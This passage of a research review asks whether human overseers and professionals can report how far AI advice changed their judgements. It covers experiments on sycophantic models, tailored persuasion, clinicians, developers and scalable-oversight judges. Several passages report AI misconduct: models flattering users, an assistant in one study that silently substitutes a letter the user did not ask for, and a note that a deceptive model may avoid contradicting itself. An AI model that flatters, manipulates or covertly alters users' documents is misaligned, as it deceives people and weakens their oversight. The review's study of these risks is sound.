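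Participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. The Transmitter reports that they frequently described such models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". These opinions of the AI show that people missed its slant, but not whether anyone noticed that their own view of the quarrel had hardened.

A change may be particularly hard to notice when it only strengthens a view the person already held. Someone who began a conversation thinking she was mostly right and ended it thinking she was entirely right has not changed sides. Similarly, an overseer who receives praise from a model for her draft verdict may keep the verdict but stop looking for reasons against it.

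An AI can make users more confident while making them less accurate, so their confidence isn't reassuring. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment by Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and Walter Quattrociocchi that used questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They deliberately chose an AI model that usually got these wrong. With access to it, people's accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The share who said they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%. Paying people for good answers raised accuracy only to 16%. People were confident because they thought the AI was right, and they may have been well aware that they were following it, since the experiment didn't ask about influence.

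### Noticing, and moving anyway

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that people can notice an AI's influence. In the study, 240 Americans with some stock market experience ranked three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and each ranking was defensible. Participants then discussed their choice with an AI that argued for a ranking of its own, and ranked the companies again.

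The AI tailored its arguments to the circumstances of half of the participants, mentioning things like their job, income, age or values. It used the same facts about the companies to argue for its ranking with both halves. Independently, it matched its manner of speaking to the personalities of half of the participants, but this had no clear effect on their rankings.

Tailoring the arguments to people's circumstances raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Rahman and colleagues also measured how far apart two rankings were by adding up the number of places each company would have to move for the two to match. On average, people who heard the untailored arguments closed about 37% of the gap between their ranking and the AI's, while those who heard the tailored ones closed about 56%.

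This design accounts for the possibility that people might change their minds on a second look without any help from AI. The researchers assigned the AI's ranking in advance, rotating through all six possible orders regardless of what the participant thought. Second thoughts alone would therefore not bring people closer to the AI's ranking on average.

Participants also reported the influence. When asked directly how much the AI had influenced them, those who heard untailored arguments gave an average rating of 4.46 on a seven-point scale. Those who heard tailored arguments, which had moved people more, gave an average of 5.20. They could tell that the AI was using information about them, too. But they didn't find it more trustworthy, more intelligent or more often right, so the effect didn't show up in those ratings.

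Self-report succeeded here at the level of groups, but the evidence for individuals is weaker. People whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved further towards it (a correlation of 0.40), partly because those who already agreed had no room to move closer. But the people who started further away reported only slightly more influence (a correlation of 0.12, which could be chance). Some of those who already agreed may reasonably have counted the AI's support as influence.

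People did better here than with autocomplete, as older research on introspection would predict, because the cause was conspicuous and plausible and they had a record of what they had thought before. The AI announced its ranking at the start and argued for it openly, and the screen showed the participant's own first ranking beside it. The essay writers in the first autocomplete experiment had no earlier rating to compare with their new one, and they encountered the AI's opinion in pieces, inside their own sentences.

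Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, compared open and hidden influence. Each of 360 participants managed a fictional investment, worked with a scripted assistant to write a letter supporting it, then decided to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant wrote the requested letter for some participants and first questioned the decision for others. For 60 people, it silently substituted a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, and 45 of them sent that letter.

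Those 60 rated the assistant's attempts to change their minds at 2.4 out of 7, about the same as people whose assistant had complied (2.6). People whose assistant had questioned the decision, or had asked permission to give its view, gave ratings between 3.9 and 4.6. But not all of the 45 were fooled. When Yang asked afterwards what they wanted, 34 said they wanted to suspend the investment, and 43% of the people with a compliant assistant had also come to want that. The other 11 still wanted to cancel. Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so even these 11 may have noticed the change and let it pass. Still, an overseer whose assistant drafts her written decision may find it easier to recognise influence in an argument she can see than in a changed sentence in a document she asked for.

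The investors moved further towards an arbitrary ranking and said so, so noticing the influence did not protect them. But they may not have needed protection. Every ranking was defensible, so an investor might hear that a steady company suited her retirement plans, agree, and willingly report that the AI had influenced her. That would not be a failure to resist if she saw no reason to. However, people who heard tailored arguments moved closer to the AI's ranking than the others did, though they did not think it any more correct than the others did, which is evidence against this interpretation.

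### Three different failures

People in these experiments failed to notice that the AI was slanted, failed to notice that they had changed, or noticed and moved anyway. The evidence for each depends heavily on what the researchers asked:

| Experiment | Measure of influence | Measure of awareness | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Opinions against a control group, and against earlier opinions | Whether the AI was balanced and whether it had influenced them | Most missed the slant; many probably missed their own change |
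| Cheng and colleagues | Feeling in the right after a flattering or a candid AI | Opinions of the AI | Many missed the slant |
| Glickman and Sharot | Change in estimates made before seeing the AI's answer | Influence of each algorithm | People underrated their change from the biased algorithm |
| Wang and colleagues | Change in rating after each source | Helpfulness of each source | People may have underrated their change |
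| Yang | Which letter people sent | Whether the assistant tried to change their mind | Some may have missed the substitution |
| Rahman and colleagues | Movement towards a preassigned ranking | Influence of the AI | The more influenced group noticed, and moved anyway |

An institution would need to respond to each failure differently. If overseers can't see a system's slant, someone else can test the system and tell them about it. That won't help an overseer who can't see that her own views have changed. She needs a record of what she used to think. If she notices the influence but goes along with it, her self-report is accurate and the institution should want to hear it, even though her awareness hasn't kept her verdict independent.

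It is uncertain how far these findings apply to trained overseers. The participants had little at stake, and most had no special knowledge of the subject and no duty to check the AI's work. An overseer has more reason to be suspicious and often has her own evidence to consult. Among Rahman and colleagues' investors, those who called themselves advanced or expert reported less influence (4.29 against 5.14). They also seemed to change their views less, although that difference could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. If it is real, the more experienced investors resisted influence better and accurately reported doing so.

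Other differences suggest that the experiments understate the problem. The experiments lasted minutes, whereas an overseer may work with one system for a year, and the bias Glickman and Sharot measured was still growing when their experiment ended. The slanted writing tools ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than the models overseers now judge. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions only in the short term, so the half-point shift might have faded within days.

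We can therefore infer very little about a safety reviewer from the sizes of these effects. It seems safer to assume that the conditions that helped people notice an AI's influence would also help her. A reviewer is more likely to know that an AI has influenced her if it argued openly for a stated conclusion and she had a record of her earlier view in front of her, and less likely if it helped to write her report. Studies of clinicians and software developers, who use AI in work they know well, are a better guide to how far experts' accounts of AI's effect on them are from the truth.

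## What happens to professionals and evaluators who work with AI?

Critical care physicians treat patients who may die and must decide quickly on incomplete evidence, so they resemble AI overseers more closely than people shopping for a camera do. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested how 228 of these physicians used advice from a fallible AI and asked them how it had affected their thinking. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Physicians treating it have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels.

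### Physicians with a fallible adviser

The AI compared each patient with 100 similar cases and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the original doctors' choices, but the advantage disappeared in several kinds of complicated case. The researchers therefore built their experiment around six complicated cases, all based on real patients.

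Each physician took four to six of these cases and chose among 14 to 16 treatments for each. The software hid the AI's advice on one randomly chosen case, which showed what physicians decided unaided. Five sepsis specialists had already rated every treatment without seeing the AI's advice. A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient. Unaided physicians made an optimal choice 47.1% of the time.

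The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice:

| What the AI showed | Optimal if physicians had always followed it | Optimal in fact | How often physicians chose a treatment the AI listed (unaided, then with AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% | 8.0%, then 26.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% | 15.6%, then 38.5% |
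| One to three options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% | 10.2%, then 4.6% |

A single recommendation from the AI led physicians to choose its plan more than three times as often as they did unaided. This increase was not clearly different for good and poor advice, so some physicians were probably following the AI without being able to tell how good its advice was. But the group still did far better than it would have by always following the AI.

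Physicians who turned down the AI's plan often chose one next to it, such as the same amount of fluid with one step more or less of vasopressors. The share choosing a neighbouring plan rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the advice was poor and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. The rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes was clear. When the advice was poor, neighbouring plans were also much more likely than distant ones to be optimal. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a surprising recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient and then move partway towards the AI's plan.

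The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain their main result. That result is also more modest than the gap between 31.8% and 56.3% suggests, because the improvement over unaided physicians, from 47.1% to 56.3%, could be due to chance. The experiment shows that these experts coped well with bad advice, but it doesn't show that they needed the advice.

An institution could easily miss this kind of influence, as the case of one patient with a kidney infection shows. Physicians could choose a conditional plan for her, giving some fluid and starting a vasopressor only if she didn't respond. The AI could not recommend conditional plans because its designers had not included them among its options. Yet physicians who saw its single recommendation chose a conditional plan for her 24 percentage points more often than unaided physicians did. A physician who saw the recommendation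 and chose a conditional plan could truthfully report rejecting the AI's plan, and a log of accepted recommendations would be consistent with that report, even though the physician might have chosen differently without the AI.

### What the physicians said about it

After each case, physicians could select any of eight ways the AI had influenced their thinking. Those who saw a single recommendation were more likely than the others to say that the AI had given them an initial plan and that it had made them second-guess their own plan. They also said more often that it had made them reassess the patient, but that difference could be due to chance. In written comments, seven physicians said the AI had made them think harder about the case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

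These reports fit what the physicians did as a group. People who start from a recommendation and then doubt it would probably end up near it, as many of these physicians did. Experts may well be able to describe some of the effects on their thinking if they are asked about particular ones soon afterward.

It is less clear that the group reporting the most influence was the most influenced. Physicians who saw several options moved towards the AI's listed treatments by 22.9 percentage points, compared with 18.8 for those who saw one recommendation. In relative terms the order reverses. The first group chose listed treatments about 2.5 times as often as unaided physicians, and the second about 3.4 times as often, because a physician is more likely to choose one of three listed treatments by coincidence than to match a single recommendation. Both calculations leave out physicians who moved to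 a neighbouring plan.

The comparison also can't show whether a particular physician was right about the AI's influence on her, because she saw each patient only once, either with the AI's advice or without it. The average for unaided physicians doesn't show what she would have chosen without advice, since they chose, among them, between seven and eight different treatments for a typical patient. If she picked the AI's plan and reported no influence, she may have been one of the 8% who would have picked it anyway.

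The questions were also about thinking, while the researchers measured choices. A physician who doubted her plan because of the AI, checked it and kept it would be right to report an influence, even though her prescription didn't change. An organisation that asks its overseers about influence should expect some reports like this, which are honest and useful but don't show whether a verdict changed.

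### Doubting the advice and following it anyway

Experts often express distrust of AI, but an older experiment suggests that institutions cannot count on them to resist its influence. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the suggestions came from an AI and others that they came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant saw six correct suggestions and two wrong ones.

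In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice as worse when it was labelled as coming from an AI. But the label had no clear effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses, so they seem to have relied on the advice just as much. The researchers suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to matter, or that the radiologists may have said what they thought was expected of them.

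About 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% gave the right one both times. Gaube and colleagues call these groups "susceptible" and "critical". Two cases are too few to establish that these are stable types of person, because if every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would fall into each group. Chance may also explain why none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who was susceptible. An institution would need to test each overseer on many more than two cases to find out which of them follow bad advice.

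Some of these radiologists might also have made the same mistakes alone. The experiment can't rule this out, because everyone in it received advice. They also had some sense that something was wrong, as Gaube and colleagues note that physicians who relied on inaccurate advice felt less confident about it.

Experts' opinions of AI also vary between experiments. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice labeled as AI higher than advice labeled as human. That experiment used only correct advice, so it didn't test whether they would catch mistakes.

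*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hospital clinicians benefit from seeing explanations of an AI's predictions, which give them something to check. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. They diagnosed nine fictional patients with acute respiratory failure, considering pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as possible conditions. Patient Safety Learning (2023) reports that a standard AI with explanations raised the clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided level. A systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm.

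The explanations gave clinicians a chance to see that the biased AI was basing its answers on the wrong things, but they mostly didn't use that chance. We can't tell from their accuracy alone whether they knew how much they were relying on the AI. A clinician who made more mistakes may have missed the bias, or may have had doubts and deferred anyway.

Explanations may have little effect in either direction. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) found that doctors followed an AI's suggestion about as closely without an explanation as with one. Several doctors said the factors in the explanation didn't make physiological sense.

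A broader review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, gives a more favourable picture of experts. It covers 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect AI advice. Incorrect advice often made clinicians less accurate, but they generally agreed with it less often than with correct advice, and it usually lowered their confidence. In two studies, experts were less susceptible to it. So clinicians have some sense of when an AI is wrong, but not enough to keep wrong advice from affecting some diagnoses.

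### Developers who felt faster

The clearest conflict between what professionals believed about AI's effect on them and what researchers measured comes from software development. This conflict is also why METR doubts the survey in which Anthropic's employees judged a model. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker and colleagues (2025) studied developers working on real tasks in projects they already knew. The developers listed each task in advance, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

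According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks. After finishing, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually made the tasks take 19% longer. Outside experts had also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers were estimating AI's effect on their speed rather than on a verdict, but like an overseer they had to compare what happened with what would have happened without AI. They had an advantage, because they did other tasks without AI during the trial and could have noticed the difference, but on average they got its direction wrong.

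The study had only 16 developers, so the slowdown is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. It is more certain that the developers misjudged the effect, because even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they estimated.

Developers can also underestimate the benefit of AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* also describes an experiment with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which freelancers all completed the same self-contained programming task. Those with the assistant were 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. Together, the two trials suggest that people are bad at estimating AI's effect on their work and can err in either direction. An institution therefore couldn't correct its overseers' estimates by subtracting a fixed amount.

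METR's second trial did not reproduce the slowdown. The trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) published the results in February. AI seemed to make the ten developers who returned from the first trial 18% faster, and the new recruits 4% faster. Both results could be due to chance, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers refused to do their most AI-friendly tasks by hand. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for this reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to this problem.

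So developers who now say that AI speeds them up may well be right. But the second trial provides no evidence that they have become better at estimating the size of the speedup, and METR still warns that such estimates can be quite unreliable.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They typically said that AI made them three times as fast, but made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

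METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR leans towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful for their work. An overseer who has read about automation bias could similarly lower her estimate of her own independence without learning anything new about herself.

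The same pattern appears outside METR's work. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (November 2026), a review of research on coding assistants, reports that developers' perceptions are more positive than objective measurements, which include many more neutral and negative results. Developers often complained about the tools' accuracy while reporting that they got more done. Like the radiologists, they could be sceptical of an AI and still misjudge its effect on their work.

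### Confidence and care

In a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each use a coding agent on six small tasks and check its work. In two of the tasks, the researchers had the agent write code with a hidden defect that broke one requirement but passed the automatic checks. The programmers knew that these checks covered only basic functions.

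Participants missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

The researchers also asked the programmers how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and these answers were more useful. The average rating was 4.14 where they had fixed the defect and 3.49 where they had missed it. The sixteen programmers who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a full point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. The programmers seem to have had some idea of how carefully they had worked, even though they were poor judges of whether it was enough.

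Programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness reflected how long they spent checking only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Programmers who generally rated themselves highly didn't spend more time checking than those who gave themselves low ratings. An institution therefore learns little about which of two overseers is more careful if one reports checking "very thoroughly" and the other "fairly thoroughly", though it may learn something if an overseer who usually says "very" starts to say "fairly".

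Some people also know that they have stopped checking the AI's output. In interviews before the experiment, one AI user said accepting unread output was "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others said they noticed only when something went wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

Most of the programmers in the experiment were of intermediate skill. The seven advanced ones fixed 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, so experts would probably do better. No group wrote the code without an agent, so the experiment cannot show how many of the missed defects were due to the agent's influence, since a programmer working alone might have overlooked the same requirement.

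### Judges of a more knowledgeable model

These problems are worse in scalable oversight because the judge usually knows less than the system. The field began with an encouraging result. In the 2022 experiment, people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts to find out how.

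One of the two tests in the 2022 experiment consisted of factual questions from many academic subjects. Longer conversations with the assistant did not help, though they should have if cross-examining it had exposed its mistakes. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The same thing happened in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

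Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people were using a simple strategy: answer the question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise take the AI's. This can beat both partners without anyone catching a mistake in the AI's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share m of the rest. Then:

accuracy of the pair = k + (1 − k) × m

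Suppose an overseer knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions with four options each. She would get 15 of the other 60 by guessing, so she would score 55% alone. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she uses its answer whenever she doesn't know her own, together they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%, which looks like successful oversight. But she corrected the model only on the 12 questions where she knew the answer and the model was wrong. On the 60 questions where she needed to judge the model, she accepted every answer, including 18 wrong ones.

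Suppose a better model gets 95 questions right, including all 40 that she knows. The pair will also score 95, so she will have contributed nothing. The strategy fails as models improve, which is when oversight matters most.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People probably send more messages about harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so the extra messages may not have been useless. The explanation also doesn't fit the other test in the 2022 experiment, which asked about long stories that people didn't have time to finish. They couldn't have known many of those answers themselves, and the number of messages made no clear difference. Something else must have helped them on that test, possibly real scrutiny of the assistant.

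Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions chosen so that few people would know the answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or medicine, and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI answered 75% of the questions correctly.

In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to an AI and then answered again. On average, the probability they gave to the AI's preferred answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their accuracy improved from about 56% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the AI every time.

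The participants weren't simply copying the AI, though. Each person faced one question on which the AI's preferred answer was wrong, and the extended version of *Confirmation bias* reports that 72 of the 192 got that question right. The overall score implies that they also rejected about 100 of the AI's 576 correct answers, so disagreeing with it lowered their total score even though it caught 72 errors.

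Not all of the 72 cases were examples of successful oversight. In 20 of them, the AI argued for the correct answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In another 40, people got the AI to contradict itself, or combined what it told them in different conversations to work out the answer. These people did scrutinize the AI, but their approach depends on a model that contradicts itself, and Recchia and colleagues point out that a competent deceiver might not.

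They also showed half of these people an argument from the AI for each of the two answers before the conversation began. This did not clearly improve overall accuracy, but in a follow-up analysis, people who had seen both arguments did better on the questions the AI got wrong. They also moved less towards its preferred answer.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The second experiment gave judges much more time. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they estimated the probability of each possible answer before reading the AI's answer, after reading it, and again after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received suggestions from the AI about what to look up.

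These suggestions made no clear difference to accuracy. Judges with them got 73% of the questions right, and judges without them got 74%. Specialists reviewed the suggestions for questions the AI had answered wrongly and thought only 39% of those suggestions would point a layperson in a useful direction.

More worryingly, the judges' own research, which is supposed to make them less dependent on the AI, made them more confident in its answer even when that answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so they were somewhat sensitive to the evidence. Confidence in wrong answers still rose among judges who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

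Recchia and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias. People often took a lack of evidence against the AI's answer as evidence for it. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". That inference is reasonable for someone who knows where to look, but a layperson with 20 minutes to research a surgical question may find nothing against a wrong answer because she doesn't know what would count against it.

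Another ten people did the same task without AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but two of them scored higher than all 106 judges who had seen the AI's answers, and two did very badly. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the AI may have raised the weakest judges' scores and lowered the strongest judges' scores towards its own 75%. If so, the average would hide a loss that matters to any institution that relies on its best overseers to catch what others miss.

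Judges are also likely to defer more as their advisers become more persuasive. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and others in which a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases. Judges agreed more often with stronger models and became less accurate as a result.

None of these oversight experiments seems to have asked the judges how much the AI had influenced them. Recchia and colleagues did ask for short accounts of their reasoning, and some judges said that they had deferred to the AI. One wrote, "I relied heavily on the guidance of the A.I suggestions", and another had gone with the AI because it is right "more often than not". These judges knew they were deferring, but the researchers picked out their comments as clear examples, so they don't show how many judges knew, or whether the judges the AI influenced most also admitted the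 most influence.

The second experiment recorded each judge's opinion just before and just after she read the AI's answer, 48 times per judge. This gives a good measure of how far the answer moved her, before any research of her own could also change her opinion. If the researchers had added one question asking her to estimate that change from memory, they could have compared her estimate with the measured change, and done so for each of 106 people.

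### The missing study

Even that would have tested laypeople. Institutions most need a study that follows experts in their own field for months, measures whether their judgements drift towards an AI's, and compares the drift with what the experts say about it. Requarth knew of no such study, and none seems to have appeared since. Several studies come close enough to show what is missing.

Becker and colleagues followed experienced developers working on their own projects over several months and compared their beliefs about their speed with measurements. METR knows of no other study that has combined a survey and an experiment on AI productivity with the same people. But the study measured how long the work took, not whether the developers had come to judge code differently, and a developer could be right about one of these and wrong about the other.

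Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period in *Evolving with AI*, analysing two years of activity logs from 800 software developers, half of whom used an AI assistant. The AI users wrote and deleted much more code, pasted in more material from outside, and switched between tasks more often. The researchers also surveyed 62 professional developers who used AI, who said they had become more productive but had noticed little change in anything else.

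The survey and the logs cover different people, so the gap between them may not mean that people failed to notice a slow change in themselves. The 62 people in the survey may have been right that their own habits had hardly changed. Also, someone who starts deleting more code may still approve the same code as before. The sepsis experiment measured experts' judgements and asked the same experts about them, but most of them finished it in less than half an hour, so it could not show a slow change.

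The missing study is also getting harder to do, because measuring drift requires experts to make some judgements without AI, and METR has found that they increasingly don't want to. One developer told METR that working the old way was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, and another completed none of the tasks that barred AI. The experts who refuse to take part may be those whose judgement has changed most.

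## Can better questions, warnings or training make self-reports reliable?

Some errors in self-reports may come from the question. Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a polling firm asked 575 voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said "more likely". Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, think these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway, not that the allegations had changed their view.

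Survey researchers call this response substitution, and an overseer could do it too. If she thinks a model is safe, she may say that its analysis made her more willing to approve it, even though she would have approved it without reading the analysis. If she distrusts the model, she may say it had no influence on her, because the form gives her no better way to express distrust.

### Asking what she would have said otherwise

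Graham and Coppock call the usual question the change format. To answer it, a person has to work out her current opinion, work out what her opinion would have been, and compare the two, all at once. They propose a counterfactual format that splits up the task. People first state their current opinion, then say how they would have answered if they hadn't known the information. Here is one oversight question in both formats, with wording adapted from a later survey by Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2025), *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?*:

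| Format | What the overseer reads | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Change | "Did the model's analysis make you think this release is more risky or less risky?" | More risky, no change, less risky |
| Counterfactual, part 1 | "You have read the model's analysis. How risky is this release?" | 0 to 10 |
| Counterfactual, part 2 | "Suppose you had not read the analysis. How would you have answered the question: how risky is this release?" | 0 to 10 |

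Suppose she answers 4 and then 5. Her first answer is Y(1), her verdict after exposure to the system. Her second is a guess at Y(0), her verdict without it. Call the guess G. Then:

reported influence = Y(1) − G = 4 − 5 = −1

If she would really have said 6, the true influence is 4 − 6 = −2, and her report is off by one point:

reported influence − true influence = Y(0) − G = 6 − 5 = 1

Her report is as accurate as her guess about the verdict she would have given without the AI. The new format doesn't make that guess easier, but it makes the request for it explicit and lets her state her actual opinion first.

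To find out how well people guess, Graham and Coppock needed to know the real effect of the information. They used facts that few respondents would have known already and chose at random who saw them. One example concerned Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Separate groups answered in each format. The estimates in the last two rows are changes in support on a seven-point scale:

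| Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Change format | 87% less likely to support him, 11% no change, 2% more likely | 24% less likely, 57% no change, 19% more likely |
| Counterfactual format | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Randomised experiment | 0.02 | −2.01 |

Answers in the change format suggested that the accusation reduced Democrats' support for Cornish and made little difference to Republicans. The experiment instead showed that Republicans turned against him sharply, while Democrats' support changed little because few had supported him in the first place. Answers in the counterfactual format showed the right pattern, but Republicans still estimated only about half of their real change.

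Across ten pieces of information and two parties, the change format got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of 20 comparisons and the counterfactual format in 3. A later list of corrections, *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)*, leaves both counts unchanged. In two of the counterfactual format's three misses, neither its estimate nor the experiment's clearly differed from zero. The original article said this was true of all three, but in the third, Democrats' reaction to Cornish, people reported a clear loss of support that the experiment didn't find.

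A coin toss would have got about 10 of the 20 wrong, so the change format did no better than guessing. But some of the real effects were close to zero, and getting the direction of those wrong is not a serious mistake. The size of the reported changes is more troubling. After reading a list of provisions in the 2017 US tax law, 58% of Democrats said it made them less supportive and 70% of Republicans said it made them more supportive. In the experiment, the list's effects in both parties were small and could have been due to chance.

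People sometimes overstate influence rather than deny it. The change format exaggerated how much people's views had moved, mostly in the direction they already leaned. When Graham and Coppock let people state their opinion before asking about change, the share reporting any change fell by about 10 percentage points. An institution that uses the change format could therefore mistake overseers with strong opinions for highly suggestible ones. It could also miss real influence, as the 57% of Republicans who reported no change suggest.

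Unlike the people in these experiments, overseers have all read the analysis by the time anyone asks whether it influenced them. Voters are in the same position after a big news story. Barari and colleagues surveyed 5,011 Americans after Donald Trump's 2023 indictment over classified documents. In the change format, 43% of Republican primary voters said the indictment made them more likely to vote for him and 16% said less likely. In the counterfactual format, the average Republican primary voter gave a 64.1% chance of voting for him and guessed it would have been 65.7% without the indictment. The first result suggests that the indictment helped Trump, and the second that it hurt him slightly. Nearly everyone had already heard the news, so no experiment could show which format was right.

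In that survey, 69% of Republican primary voters gave the same answer about their vote with and without the indictment. Many were probably unmoved, but some may have repeated their first answer to save effort or anchored their second answer to it. Barari and colleagues list both as untested weaknesses. Either would make influence look smaller than it is, as would the tendency to remember one's old opinions as similar to one's new ones, which misled the students who changed their minds about busing. An institution that switches to the counterfactual format should expect fewer false reports of influence but might get more false denials.

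### What she needs to know to correct herself

An overseer who suspects that a system has swayed her might try to undo the effect. In 1994, Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed research on unwanted influences on judgement, which they called mental contamination. On their account, a person can correct for such an influence only if she notices it, wants to correct it, knows its direction and size, and has enough control over her judgement to adjust it.

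Any of these steps can fail. An overseer may notice an influence and want to correct for it, but not know whether it raised or lowered the score she gave. Even if she knows its direction and size, it may still affect her judgment. For example, if an anchor made her think of an attractive kitchen, knowing why she thought of it doesn't make the kitchen less attractive.

Making people aware of an influence has unpredictable results. Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), found that awareness removed the influence in some studies, led people to correct too little or too much in others, and sometimes made no difference.

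The arithmetic of the counterfactual format shows why size is such a problem. To correct her verdict, an overseer subtracts the influence she believes the system had:

corrected verdict = Y(1) − reported influence = Y(1) − (Y(1) − G) = G

Her corrected verdict is her guess at what she would have said without the analysis. Suppose she would have given a risk score of 6 without it and gives 4 with it. If she thinks the analysis lowered her score by three points, she corrects to 7 and overshoots by one. If the analysis had no influence and left her score at 6, but she thinks it lowered the score by two, she corrects to 8 and introduces a two-point error.

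Petty, Wegener and White found this kind of overcorrection in experiments on persuasion (*Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, 1998). In the first, 120 Ohio State University students read an interview in which a college official either praised their university over a rival or insulted it. They then read the official's speech in favour of compulsory exams for final-year students. The researchers also told some students not to let their opinion of the official affect their ratings.

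Without the instruction, students tended to like the exams more when the likeable official proposed them, though the difference was small enough to be chance. With it, they liked the exams slightly more when the insulting official proposed them, mainly because students who had read that official became more favourable. In the second experiment, the speaker's likeability had no effect on people who were thinking carefully about the message until the researchers asked them to correct for it. They then corrected for an influence that hadn't been there, which made the disliked speaker more persuasive than the liked one.

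The instruction also didn't make argument quality matter more. Students given strong arguments were more favourable than students given weak ones, by about the same amount whether or not they were trying to correct. An institution that tells its overseers "don't let the AI sway you" may get verdicts that lean away from the AI without the overseers checking what it wrote any more closely.

People can also overcorrect when an institution withdraws information. *Overcorrection* describes a study in which people compared two job candidates. Both had two positive letters of recommendation, but one also had a negative letter that turned out to be irrelevant. People rated that candidate higher, although the relevant evidence was the same for both. If a laboratory tells reviewers to disregard a reassuring analysis because it came from a faulty test, the reviewers could judge the model more harshly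 than if they had never seen the analysis.

An overseer has reason to correct for the influence of a list's order or a choice of words, but not for the influence of evidence. If a sound argument changed the overseer's mind, correcting for it would be a mistake, even if the correction were perfectly accurate.

### A warning that reduced persuasion

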